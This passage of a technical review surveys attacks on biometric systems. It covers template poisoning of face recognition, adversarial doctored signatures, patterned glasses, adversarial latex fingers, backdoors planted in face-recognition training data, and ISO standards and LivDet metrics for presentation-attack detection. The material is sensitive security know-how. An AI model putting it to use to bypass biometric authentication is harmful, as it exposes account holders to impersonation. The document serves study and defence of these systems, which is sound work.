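The logarithm slightly overstates the attacker's progress. Adding up the individual steps shows that he needs 201.

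The formulas printed in the 2012 paper use the threshold θ where this derivation uses the maximum step *r*. With the numbers above, they give 60 fakes for the finite window and about 4,024 for the infinite one. This must be a misprint. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the maximum step from 1 to 0.25, so a finite-window attack should need 120 fakes instead of 30, but under the printed formula the number falls from 60 to 38. Both Barreno and colleagues and Kloft and Laskov divide the distance by the radius, and the 2012 paper gives the maximum step correctly just before the faulty line. Its experiments simulated the attack step by step, so the misprint should not affect them.

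The attacker does not have to move the template all the way to his own face, because the system accepts him once the template is close enough to it. With an acceptance threshold of 0.4, the template has to be within a distance of 1.5.

| Result for the attacker | Finite window | Infinite window |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts his own face | 15 fakes | 37 fakes |
| The victim's template becomes his | 30 fakes | 201 fakes |

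The infinite window protects the customer much less than the figure of 201 suggests, because the attacker uses most of those fakes after already gaining access.

### Forty people and a webcam

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 2,400 webcam images, 60 for each of 40 people. They took the pictures in two sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and expressions. For each person, they used ten images to build the system and the template, ten to set the two thresholds, and forty for testing. They set the acceptance threshold for a false accept rate of 1 per cent, and the update threshold at the point where no impostor in the second set of images triggered an update.

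Each of the 40 people served as a victim for the other 39, which gave 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. Under the finite window policy, most attacks replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 fakes. The researchers concentrated on the first ten fakes, since in many settings an attacker could hardly submit more without being noticed.

| Finite window | Attacker accepted with his own face | Victim accepted |
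|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | About 1% for most victims | Under 50% for several people |
| After 5 fakes | 10 to 20% | Almost unchanged |
| After 10 fakes | Close to 50% for most victims | Clearly lower for most victims |

After five fakes, the attacker's chance of getting in had risen at least tenfold, but the victim would have had little reason to complain. After ten, the system was much more likely to accept the attacker than the victim.

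The infinite window slowed the attack considerably, but the attacker's chances still rose noticeably after a few fakes. Starting with five enrolment images instead of ten halved the number of fakes needed under either policy, as the formulas predict. Biggio and colleagues concluded that a system that adapts faster to its customers is also easier to poison. Barreno and colleagues had expected such a tradeoff in learning systems generally.

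The system was weak even before the attack, rejecting several of its enrolled users more than half the time. The attack was also simulated. The ideal fake lies exactly at the edge of the update region, so printing the face and photographing it again could push it outside. A real attacker would have to leave a margin and therefore use more fakes.

The simulation also assumed that the victim did not use the system, so only fakes updated her template. Kloft and Laskov had studied the case in which honest data arrives too. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the points and the window is finite, he can move the centre by no more than ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long he continues. By this bound, he would have to supply more than 75 per cent of the updates to move a template by three times the maximum step, and more than 60 per cent to move it by 1.5 times, which was enough to be accepted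 with the thresholds above.

That limit assumes that the system learns from every honest sample, so it may not protect even a customer who uses the system daily. In the face experiment, the update threshold was so strict that for most people no genuine image triggered an update, and their visits would not have pulled the template back. A very strict threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, but it may also mean that the system learns only from his samples.

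### What the attacker has to know

The 2012 simulation assumed that the attacker knew everything: how the system represents faces, the victim's template, the scoring formula, the update policy and both thresholds. Security researchers often start from this assumption because it gives the worst case. A real attacker working with printouts would be unlikely to know all of this.

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) relaxed the assumption of full knowledge. Its attacker knows the algorithms and thresholds but not the victim's template. He starts with a photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network, that resembles the template closely enough to trigger the first update. In the paper's example, with a template averaged from five images, he needed more fakes than an attacker with full knowledge, but both already had a high chance of acceptance halfway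 through the attack. Keeping the template secret therefore delays the attack more than it prevents it, at least for people whose pictures are easy to find.

The 2012 study had also used only one matcher and one template per person. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), Biggio, Didaci and colleagues found that the attack could succeed against different matchers and systems that store several templates per person, and under more realistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Other researchers later tried template poisoning on deep networks.

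Roli and colleagues suggest storing several templates for each user so that an attack doesn't lock the victim out, since her remaining templates still match her face. This can also hide the attack, because a lockout is the symptom most likely to make her complain. If the attacker replaces one template out of five, both of them may be able to use the account, and nobody has a reason to investigate.

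### The 2015 review

The Cagliari group had meanwhile developed a general method for describing attackers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a journal article published in April 2014, uses the Berkeley axes, including loss of privacy, a third kind of security violation that later work had added. The article treats anything a system collects in operation and later learns from as training data, so showing a fake face to a camera during everyday use can count as an attack on training.

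The general method was incomplete for biometrics because it dealt only with attackers who manipulate data. Roli and colleagues state that it leaves out attacks on physical equipment such as sensors. The IBM list covers those attacks but not the attacker's aims or knowledge. In 2015, Biggio and colleagues combined the method with the list in their review *Adversarial biometric recognition*, which is openly available from the University of Cagliari.

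The review appeared in a magazine issue on biometric security and privacy. *Guest Editorial*, by Evans, Marcel and colleagues, introduces the issue's eight articles, including a survey of cancelable biometrics that Ratha co-wrote. By then, Ratha, one of the originators of the list of attack points, was writing for the same readers as the people applying machine learning attacks to biometrics.

However, they used the word "evasion" differently. Evans and colleagues use it to mean disguising a trait to avoid being recognised, as the travellers with altered fingerprints did. Biggio and colleagues use it in the machine learning sense, which includes impersonating a customer.

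### Eleven points, with some renumbering

A chapter of Russu's thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), presents the work behind the review. Its diagram follows a sample from the sensor through the feature extractor to the matcher, which compares it with each of the customer's stored templates. A fusion rule combines the resulting scores into one, and can also combine scores from different traits, such as a face and a finger. The system then compares the combined score with the acceptance threshold. If the system updates its templates, it also compares the score with the update threshold, and an arrow leads back to the template database.

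The diagram has 11 numbered attack points. Russu credits the first eight to the 2001 paper on minutiae by Ratha and colleagues, and sorts all 11 into Jain and colleagues' four groups. This is clear evidence of influence, but some of the numbers have different meanings than they did in 2001.

| Number | IBM list of 2001 | Russu's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Sensor to template channel | The same |
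| 8 | Decision on its way to the application | Acceptance threshold |
| 9 | None | Fusion rule |
| 10 | None | Update threshold |
| 11 | None | Update policy |

Jain and colleagues treated point 8 as a connection and grouped it with the interfaces, where encryption is the main defence, while Russu treats it as a component and groups it with the software modules. Russu's numbering therefore no longer has a separate point for an attack in which a thief changes "reject" to "accept" on the cable to the bank.

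Hafemann and colleagues say that the extension covers both adaptive systems and multimodal ones, which use more than one trait. This is more accurate than Russu's description of points 9 to 11 as weaknesses of adaptive systems, because a fusion rule is also useful in a system that never updates.

The longer lists of 2005 and 2007 had expanded outwards to administrators, identity documents and enrolment. This list instead adds the system's internal rules for combining scores and revising its own templates, and is the first numbered list in this report to include template self-update.

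### Combining places with aims and knowledge

In this scheme, the attack points describe both the attacker's capability, meaning where he can act, and his knowledge, meaning which parts he understands. The two can differ. An attacker who shows a printed face to the camera acts at point 1, but he may know the matcher at point 5 and the update policy at point 11. The number of fakes in a poisoning attack depends on that knowledge.

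Capability also includes whether the attacker can influence only verification or enrolment and updates too. This is the causative axis of Barreno and colleagues in biometric terms. Russu uses it, together with the attacker's goal, to define three main scenarios:

| Scenario | Goal | What the attacker influences | Earlier work that Russu places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Impersonate a customer | Verification | Matsumoto's gelatine fingers |
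| Poisoning | Impersonate a customer or lock her out | Enrolment or updates | The 2012 and 2013 attacks on face templates |
| Privacy | Learn a customer's template | Verification | Hill climbing by Adler and by Galbally |

Some of the older experiments do not fit a single scenario. The 11 systems Matsumoto tested also enrolled the gelatine fingers, so half of that experiment was about enrolment. Hill climbing can reveal something close to a template, and Russu regards it as preparation for another attack. But Uludag and Martinez-Diaz counted an attack as successful when the system accepted the artificial minutiae, which is impersonation. The same series of queries can serve either goal, so the scenario depends on what the attacker wants.

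Earlier work on biometric security had described some attacks on weaknesses that pattern recognition algorithms themselves introduce, but had not treated these attacks systematically. Une and colleagues had found an input that a vein matcher accepts for everyone, and Adler had described how specially designed enrolments could shift a threshold for all users. Russu therefore goes too far in writing that all earlier work had disregarded these weaknesses.

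The review also took ideas for defence from machine learning. One is to randomize the system's output so that the attacker gets imperfect feedback. Russu lists this among the measures that nobody had yet considered for biometrics, but Uludag had tested a version of it in 2006, when he replaced the scores of failed attempts with random numbers. Russu's more useful point is a warning that hill climbing may still work when a system hides the score and reveals only yes or no, because researchers had already reconstructed the behaviour of other classifiers from their decisions alone.

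### A composite face

Russu works through two attacks to show what the scheme can do. In the first, the attacker wants to impersonate a customer whose account holds several face templates. The system computes a score for each template and averages the scores. The attacker knows how the system does this and has several photographs of the customer, though not the ones she enrolled with.

He builds a copy of the scoring rule on his own computer, using his photographs in place of her templates, rather than printing the photographs and trying them one by one. He then uses gradient ascent to look for the face with the highest average score, repeatedly changing the face in the direction that raises the score fastest. The result is a list of eigenface proportions, which he can turn back into a picture and print.

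In the example, the attacker has three photographs, which score 0.46, 0.52 and 0.56 on the real system, while the composite scores 0.63. Each photograph has its own lighting and expression, and a composite can presumably come closer to the templates as a group than any single photograph does.

This is hill climbing without querying the bank. The attacker improves the fake entirely on his own copy and submits it to the bank only once, so hiding the score or limiting the number of tries would make no difference. One composite of one person is little evidence of how often the method would succeed. A score of 0.56 was not enough to get in, and Russu does not say whether 0.63 would have been.

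### Undoing a poisoned update

The second example is again template poisoning, but with a defence that the Cagliari group calls template sanitization. It assumes that a customer's own samples pull her template in various directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker's fakes all pull it the same way.

After each update, the system compares the current template with the one from *k* updates earlier. If the distance between them exceeds a limit, the system restores the earlier template and can alert an administrator. In Russu's test on one pair of people, the system first handled a few genuine and impostor attempts, which changed little. The defence then detected the attack after four fakes. Without the defence, the attack succeeded.

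Choosing the limit is the hard part. In the finite-window example above, each fake moves the template by 0.1, so a limit above 0.5 over five updates would never catch the attacker. If the operator sets the limit at 0.4, the attacker can place his fakes a little closer to the current template, so that each moves it by only 0.08. Five fakes then move it by exactly 0.4, and the system raises no alarm. He needs 38 fakes instead of 30 to replace the template.

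Russu acknowledges that an attacker could slip past this way, but says it would take significantly more fakes. A limit of 0.4 requires about a quarter more fakes. A limit of 0.1 would raise the number to 150 but also undo more of the legitimate updates. Ageing is a particular difficulty because it also changes a face steadily in one direction, and tracking it is one of the main reasons for updating templates.

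## Learned feature extractors and the old attack points, 2016 to 2026

Deep neural networks replaced the eigenface systems that the Cagliari group poisoned. A network passes an image of a face through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in one common design. The network is trained on labelled photographs to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The system stores a customer's embedding as her template.

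A face recognition network usually isn't trained on the customer's own face. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics: Trust, but Verify*, report that such networks are trained mainly on 8 million images from the MS-Celeb-1M collection, and that one fingerprint network was trained on 445,000 prints of 38,291 fingers. A manufacturer may get the images or the trained network from somebody else.

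In 2001, an attack at point 3 meant altering the feature extractor's software. An attacker can make a learned extractor fail without changing its code. Someone who can tamper with the training images can plant a backdoor in the network. If that is not possible, the attacker may look for an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to make the trained network produce the wrong result.

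An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate these changes from its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the output. The simplest method takes a single step in the most damaging direction:

X̃ = X + ε × ∇J / ‖∇J‖

Here X is the original image, J measures the network's error, ∇J is its gradient and ε sets the size of the change. As with Russu's composite face, the attacker can compute the change on his own copy of the network without querying the real system. The resulting image often fools other networks trained for the same task, so he may be able to use a substitute network instead.

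### Doctored signatures

In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues added adversarial examples to the attack-point diagram of a system that checks handwritten signatures, and described three attacks. In the first, the attacker doctors the image before the system captures it, for instance when a banking app asks for a photograph of a cheque. In the second, an insider alters the signature images on file so that they still look right to a clerk but lead the system to accept somebody else. In the third, the attacker feeds doctored signatures to a system that updates itself. The first two correspond to points 1 and 6 of the 2001 list, and the third to the update policy, which is point 11 in Russu's version. Hafemann and colleagues' own diagram numbers the three attacks 1, 5 and 7.

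A forger can use the first attack to make the system accept his forgery, while a dishonest customer may use it to make the system reject her own signature, so that the person she paid by cheque cannot cash it.

Hafemann and colleagues tested both on four collections of signatures, with between 55 and 160 signers each. They compared a deep network called SigNet with CLBP, a hand-designed extractor that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, and used four attack methods. The fast gradient method takes the single step described above, and the Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest change that works. Simulated annealing makes random changes guided by the score, much like hill climbing. The decision-based method needs only the system's yes-or-no decision. CLBP's output does not change smoothly, so the two gradient methods, fast gradient and Carlini–Wagner, do not work on it.

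The table gives the success rates of an attacker who knows the whole system.

| Extractor | Method | Genuine signature rejected | Another person's signature accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigNet | Fast gradient | 98% | 1% | 20% |
| SigNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| SigNet | Simulated annealing | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| SigNet | Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 2% |
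| CLBP | Simulated annealing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLBP | Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every method could get a genuine signature rejected, but only Carlini–Wagner could reliably get a forgery accepted, and it needed larger changes to do so. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the average change was 1.4 for a genuine signature, 3.6 for a skilled forgery and 6.6 for another person's signature. A likely reason is that an attacker can get a genuine signature rejected by moving it in almost any direction away from the customer's samples, while a forger has to reach the small region around them.

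These figures are for one of two kinds of classifier. With the other, a simpler linear one, the results for SigNet were similar, but CLBP let through 37 to 46 per cent of the doctored forgeries, so a hand-designed extractor does not guarantee safety.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge reduced his success at getting forgeries accepted more than his success at getting genuine signatures rejected. When he had the network but not the signatures used to train the customer's classifier, Carlini–Wagner still got 83 per cent of skilled forgeries accepted. When he also had to train a substitute network on other signers, that fell to 2 per cent, and no attack that started from another person's signature succeeded. With the substitute, he could still get genuine signatures rejected 64 per cent of the time using the fast gradient method, but only 9 per cent using Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner, the more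 refined attack, seems to have fitted its changes too closely to the substitute.

Erasing faint marks from the background worked better alone than combined with training the network on adversarial examples. Erasing alone cut the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate at spoiling signatures from 100 to about 20 per cent. Adversarial training alone left the rate at 100 per cent but more than doubled the size of the changes the attacker had to make. With both defences in place, the rate was about 76 per cent, presumably because the larger changes survived the erasing. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the erasing can allow for it.

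All these images went to the software digitally, so the results apply more directly to a service that accepts pictures from its customers than to a scanner in a bank. A printer can add ink to a real signature but cannot remove any, and in early trials this restriction alone increased the necessary change by half.

### Poisoning a template with coloured glasses

The 2012 attack on face templates relied on printed faces. *Biometric Backdoors* points out that if a camera accepts printouts, the attacker can hold up a photograph of the victim whenever he likes and has no need to poison the template. The attacker in this study instead uses his own face and wears coloured glasses.

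He starts with a picture of himself, *x*, and one of the victim, *y*. A program then looks for frame colours δ that minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖

where *f* is the feature extractor. The program may change only the pixels of the frames, about 9 per cent of the image, and it favours smooth patterns in printable colours. As it runs, it saves a series of patterns that take the attacker's embedding gradually towards the victim's.

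The attacker wears glasses with a pattern that should be just enough to get him accepted as the victim. The system adds his picture to the victim's template, which extends the accepted region slightly towards his real face, so his next glasses need to disguise him less. Eventually the system accepts him without glasses. He does not know where the accepted region ends, but he can practise on other people's pictures to learn which patterns tend to work. The system accepted about 80 per cent of the pictures he chose this way.

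The experiment covered 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, three networks and three kinds of matcher. The system added every accepted picture to the template, a policy the study compares to Apple's Face ID. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses.

| What the matcher compares a new face with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
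|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary learned around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Averaging dilutes each poisoned sample, but when a matcher uses only the nearest sample, a single poisoned one has its full effect. In all three cases the victim could still log in almost as easily as before, because her old samples stayed in the template.

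These success rates assume that the attacker has a copy of the network. When he designed the glasses on a different network, success after ten attempts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent, and was typically around 15. Most failures happened at the first stage, when no pattern produced a picture that the real system would accept. Even this black-box attacker could practise on the target system to learn which patterns to try.

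Nobody wore the glasses. The researchers drew them onto photographs, so lighting, reflections and a badly fitting frame had no chance to interfere.

The study also proposes a detector. The Cagliari group's defence had looked at how far a template moved, but a customer who grows a beard also moves her template, or his, a long way. The new detector looks at direction. If two consecutive updates differ from the template's centre by the vectors *a* and *b*, it calculates

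cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

and raises an alarm if the result is too close to 1. Like the earlier defence, it relies on poisoned samples all pulling the same way.

The researchers compared poisoned sequences with more than a million legitimate updates. They set the detector so that the share of attacks it missed equalled the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged. This equal error rate was 5 to 8 per cent overall, depending on the network, and 11 to 15 per cent for customers wearing glasses, because sunglasses also shift an embedding in a consistent direction. At that setting, the detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks by the second poisoned sample.

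On a phone that updates its template 20 times a day, a false alarm rate of 8 per cent would mean one or two alarms daily, which would be a nuisance. Everyday use might produce fewer, because the test sequences were deliberately difficult and included, for example, a run of pictures with a beard. A more serious problem is that the detector needs two samples to compare, and against a nearest-sample matcher the first alone gave the attacker a 38 to 61 per cent chance of success. The poisoned sequences also came from the original attack, which was not designed to hide its direction.

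### Fake fingers designed for the detector

By the late 2010s, the best fingerprint liveness detectors were also deep networks, so the defence at attack point 1 had the same weakness as learned feature extractors.

Fooling a fingerprint liveness detector with a doctored image seemed to require access to the cable behind the sensor, where an attacker could insert the image. In *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain* (2021), Casula, Orrù and colleagues instead altered images of fake fingerprints until the detector classified them as live, printed the altered images, made new fakes from the prints and pressed those on the sensor. About 28 per cent of the fakes passed on a single try, and nearly all passed with ten tries.

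That result concerns only the detector. To get into an account, the fake must also match the customer's template, and changes that get the fake past the detector may ruin the minutiae. Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the detector and matcher together in *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach*.

They started with images of 248 latex fakes that a detector had caught. Their program changed only the fingerprint, because marks in the background would not survive the casting. It also reduced the image to black and white after each round, and in the most successful version thickened the ridges so that they would print well. The researchers printed the negative on a transparent sheet, poured latex over it and let it dry for one to three days. As a control, they made fakes from the original images without adversarial changes, and the detector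 gave almost all of these fakes scores near zero.

The best version got past both detector and matcher in 2.82 per cent of single tries on a system whose workings the researchers knew. With ten tries per fake, the figure rose above 40 per cent. The two percentages must have different denominators, because ten tries that each succeed 2.82 per cent of the time can break at most 28.2 per cent of cases. The lower figure apparently includes fingerprints for which the digital attack failed and the researchers never made a fake.

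They then tested the same fakes on eight systems from international competitions, without using any knowledge of how those systems worked. Results varied widely, and in the worst case 93.09 per cent of presentations got past the detector and 37.09 per cent past the whole system. This is stronger evidence of a practical threat than the signature experiments, since the only equipment the attacker needed was a sensor, a printer, some latex and a detector of his own to practise on. He also needed a usable image of the victim's print and skill with latex, because its thickness affected the result.

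The paper's diagram has nine numbered points and shows the fake-finger detector separately, between the sensor and the feature extractor. The paper cites the 2015 Cagliari review for the vulnerable points, and none of its 37 references is to the IBM researchers' work. By 2024, a new biometrics paper could take the list of attack points entirely from machine learning work derived from it.

### The pipeline redrawn

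Jain, Deb and Engelsma instead simplified the diagram to a sensor, a feature extractor, a matcher and a database of enrolled templates. Around it they arranged five reasons to distrust a biometric system, most of which don't involve an attacker: poor performance on noisy inputs, bias between demographic groups, weak security, decisions that nobody can explain, and loss of privacy.

Under security, they keep the three kinds of attack they consider the most serious threats. These are presentation attacks on the sensor, adversarial attacks on the feature extractor, and theft and reconstruction of templates at the database and matcher. They no longer list the connections between components as separate attack points, although replay and other injection attacks on those connections still existed, and standards committees later returned to these attacks.

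Their example of an adversarial attack shows why the feature extractor had become so prominent. With the threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent, ArcFace, a leading face recognition network, recognised 99.82 per cent of genuine pairs in a standard test. After a program called AdvFaces altered the images, ArcFace recognised 0.17 per cent. Like the spoiled signatures, these are failures to recognise the right person, so they are weak evidence of how easily someone could impersonate a chosen victim.

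One of the three kinds of attack can also enable another. An applicant could submit an adversarial photograph at enrolment, and a border gate would later match his real face to an innocent person's record. Jain, Deb and Engelsma note that researchers usually defend against one kind at a time, even though an operator cannot know in advance which will come. They call for a single detector that covers all three. This is a reasonable aim, but existing detectors had trouble generalising even within a single kind. A leading detector's accuracy on one fake-finger material fell below 10 per cent when researchers left that material out of its training.

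### Backdoors in face recognition networks

Face recognition was an early test case for backdoors planted through training data. In 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues motivated their attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* by pointing out that payment apps had begun to rely on face recognition. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) described a backdoor meant to let its holder pass as any user instead of one chosen victim.

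Many of these attacks assumed a closed set, in which the network sorts faces into a fixed list of people it has seen in training. A real system has to handle an open set, because its customers enrol after training. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth et al., 2025) showed that closed-set backdoors perform poorly on open sets. The paper presents a backdoor that does work, but planting it involves changing the training loss function, so the attacker must control the training.

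*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) questions whether attackers can usually reach the training data, and proposes an attack that doesn't modify the network. An accomplice enrols while wearing a specially computed pattern that dominates the embedding, and other people can later match the accomplice's template by wearing the same pattern.

*SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence so far on complete systems. Its pipeline runs three networks in sequence. A face detector finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, which an ordinary program uses to straighten the picture. An antispoofer then decides whether the face is live, and a feature extractor computes the embedding. The attacker poisons the training data of only one of the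 three networks.

The main attack again involves an accomplice, who enrols while wearing a trigger, a pattern that activates the backdoor. Anyone else who wears the trigger should then match the accomplice's template. The attacker can plant the backdoor in the feature extractor by, for example, adding the trigger to training images of many people and labelling them all as one person. Poisoning 5 per cent of the images was enough, without changing the training procedure.

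The researchers combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 systems, and tested 15 attacks on them with 4,096 images of 256 people. They measured each attack by its survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share passed as live × share of pairs matched

Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of the faces that carry a trigger, the antispoofer passes 80 per cent of those, and the extractor matches 98 per cent of the surviving pairs. The survival rate is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 74 per cent.

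| Poisoned network | What the backdoor does | Highest survival rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Face detector | Misplaces the landmarks | 93.4% |
| Antispoofer | Passes a fake face as live | 82.5% |
| Face detector | Finds a face where there is none | 71.8% |
| Feature extractor | Gives different people similar embeddings | 71.3% |

The figures for the antispoofer and extractor come from one of the 20 systems, so the order may differ in others. Still, the most successful attack poisoned only the detector, the first of the three networks. In training images of faces with the trigger, the attacker rotated the landmarks by 30 degrees. When the trigger was present, the trained detector then misplaced the eyes and mouth, which caused the straightening program to twist the face. In one system the antispoofer, which had not been trained on such faces, passed 97.6 per cent of them as live. The extractor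 then gave twisted faces of different people similar embeddings.

Feature extractors depend heavily on this straightening step. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that it raised the accuracy of one well-known network from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent, removing about two thirds of its errors.

A backdoor in the extractor worked up to 100 per cent of the time in isolation, but less often in the whole system. The antispoofer stopped about four fifths of the faces that had a small patch as the trigger, so they never reached the poisoned extractor. Faces covered by a faint wave pattern got through more often, but such a pattern is easier to add to a photograph than to wear. Poisoning the antispoofer itself removes this obstacle. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) likewise found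 that replacing part of a detector's training data could make it miss chosen fakes.

The need for an accomplice is an important limitation, because these attacks let a group of people share one enrolled identity but do not give access to the account of an unsuspecting customer. They could still defeat a door lock or a border gate. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to plant a pattern that would match many ordinary users, a learned counterpart of the always-accepted input X₀, but it never succeeded more than 15.2 per cent of the time, even against the extractor alone.

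### One input, several components

Researchers have assigned adversarial examples to at least three different attack points. Hafemann and colleagues put them at the sensor when the attacker alters a signature before capture. Casula and colleagues put digital adversarial examples on the connection after the sensor, and Jain, Deb and Engelsma put them at the feature extractor. They disagree because an attack point can mean either the place where the attacker gets in or the component that fails. The two are the same for most entries on the 2001 list. For example, someone who installs a Trojan horse in the feature extractor gets in at the component that fails. X₀, sent at point 4 to exploit a fault at point 5, was an early exception.

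With learned components the exception has become common.

| Attack | Where the attacker gets in | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored signature | Sensor, or an uploaded image | Feature extractor and classifier |
| Coloured glasses | Sensor | Feature extractor, then the stored template |
| Latex finger with adversarial changes | Sensor | Fake-finger detector |
| Backdoor in the face detector | Training data, then the sensor | Face detector, antispoofer and feature extractor |

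The first three attacks can all count as attacks at point 1 if they are grouped by place of entry, along with Matsumoto's gelatine fingers. That grouping is still useful for deciding what to encrypt, but it is too coarse for choosing other defences, because each attack calls for a change to a different component. The latex finger succeeds only if one component fails while the matcher works properly and recognises the victim's minutiae.

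The backdoor's first step falls outside the numbered attack points, because the attacker tampers with a collection of training images, perhaps years before anyone installs the sensor. Testing the components separately can also mislead. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, a clean antispoofer blocked most patch triggers meant for a poisoned extractor. In one system, however, it passed nearly all the twisted faces from a poisoned detector, even though a test of the antispoofer alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

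## Standards for presentation and injection attacks, 2016 to 2026

Early experiments didn't give buyers of fingerprint readers a usable measure of how well the devices resisted fakes. *Network Computing* counted how many devices it fooled, Matsumoto counted how often gelatine fingers got past a whole system, and Chen and Jain counted how many fakes their detector caught. Each used different fakes, so nobody could compare the results. International standards later made such tests repeatable, at first by excluding most of the points where an attacker can interfere.

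### One point out of nine

ISO and IEC, which jointly publish international technology standards, began by defining terms. Part 1 of their *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), which engineers usually call 30107-1, defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device that aims to interfere with the system's operation. Whatever the attacker presents is a presentation attack instrument, and presentation attack detection (PAD) is the use of automatic methods to tell attacks from honest use.

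Attack instruments include fake fingers, dead people's fingers, and living fingers with altered ridges, like those of the travellers whom Japanese police arrested in 2009. The standard classifies such people as concealers, who want to avoid recognition. Impostors want the system to match them to someone else, either a particular person or anyone enrolled.

Liveness detection is only one kind of presentation attack detection (PAD). An attacker who poisons a face template by wearing coloured glasses would pass a perfect liveness test because he is alive, but his glasses are still an attack instrument.

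In August 2023 ISO and IEC issued the second edition of *Biometric presentation attack detection*, mainly to align its terms with the other parts of the series. One change affects what counts as an attack. The 2016 edition contrasted attacks with "normal" presentations, made as the system's policy intends, while the new edition contrasts them with bona fide presentations, made without intent to interfere. The difference now rests entirely on intention, which PAD cannot infer, according to both editions. A laboratory knows which attempts were attacks because it made the fakes, but the operator of a border gate does not.

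A diagram in 30107-1 shows several points of attack, nine according to later standards documents, but the standard covers only point 1, where someone presents a trait or an object to a properly working sensor. It does not cover replacing or modifying the sensor, interfering with the channel behind it, or assessing the security of the whole system. The 2023 edition also excludes morphing, in which an applicant enrols with a picture blended from two faces so that both people can use the record.

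Choosing a single attack point made testing practical. Without access to the manufacturer's code, a laboratory can cast 100 latex fingers, press them on a sensor and count how many get through, and another laboratory can repeat the test on a competitor's sensor. An attack on the template database, by contrast, depends on the software around one installation, so testers could infer little from its success about other installations.

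A good PAD result covers very little of the IBM list. A fingerprint reader could detect every latex finger and still send its images over an unprotected cable. Someone who compares two products by their PAD results alone may therefore choose the one that is easier to break into.

### Three error rates

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) sets out how to test PAD and report the results. It first appeared in 2017, and the second edition came out in January 2023. Testers use three main measures:

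- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector takes for bona fide presentations.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostors' presentation attacks that the whole system accepts. The fake has to get past the detector and also match the victim's template.

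If a detector misses 20 of 100 fakes and the matcher matches 15 of those 20 to the victim, the APCER is 20 per cent and the IAPAR is 15 per cent. The APCER is useful to someone who builds detectors, while the IAPAR is closer to what a bank wants to know.

Testers should calculate the APCER separately for each type of instrument. Suppose a laboratory tries three kinds of fake finger on one reader.

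| Material | Fakes presented | Fakes missed | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latex | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Gelatine | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Wood glue | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All three | 900 | 72 | 8% |

An overall rate of 8 per cent understates the risk because it assumes an attacker who picks materials at random, in the proportions the laboratory used. A real attacker will find out which material works and use it, in this case wood glue. Henniger and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they scored an attack tree by its easiest branch.

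The laboratory can also easily improve the average without any change to the product. If it adds another 900 latex fakes and the reader misses 1 per cent of them, the total becomes 81 misses in 1,800, or 4.5 per cent, but the rate for wood glue is still 60 per cent.

Separate rates cover only the instruments that evaluators thought to test. A backdoored face detector might have an APCER of zero on every known kind of mask and still fail whenever someone holds up the trigger pattern.

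### LivDet 2025

LivDet, a competition that began in 2009, is the best public source of current figures for fingerprints. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) describe its ninth edition in *LivDet2025*. Several of them work at the University of Cagliari, where the extended list of attack points also originated.

For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data. Each team had to find its own and declare what it used, which made it harder to tune a detector to the competition. Three systems, UNIFESP, jiiov and Derm C, entered the main track, which was for contact sensors. Derm C came from Dermalog, which also made one of the two scanners in the test.

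The organisers made some of the fakes in the traditional way, with the finger's owner cooperating. They made the rest with ScreenSpoof, a method that starts from a photograph of a print left on a smartphone screen and is much closer to what a thief could do. The ranges in the table cover the two scanners.

| System | Genuine fingers the detector rejected (BPCER) | Traditional fakes it missed (APCER) | ScreenSpoof fakes it missed (APCER) | Fakes the whole system accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine attempts the whole system rejected |
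|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 8.5–14.8% | 14.1–28.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| jiiov | 1.3% | 6.5–7.0% | 46.5–49.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
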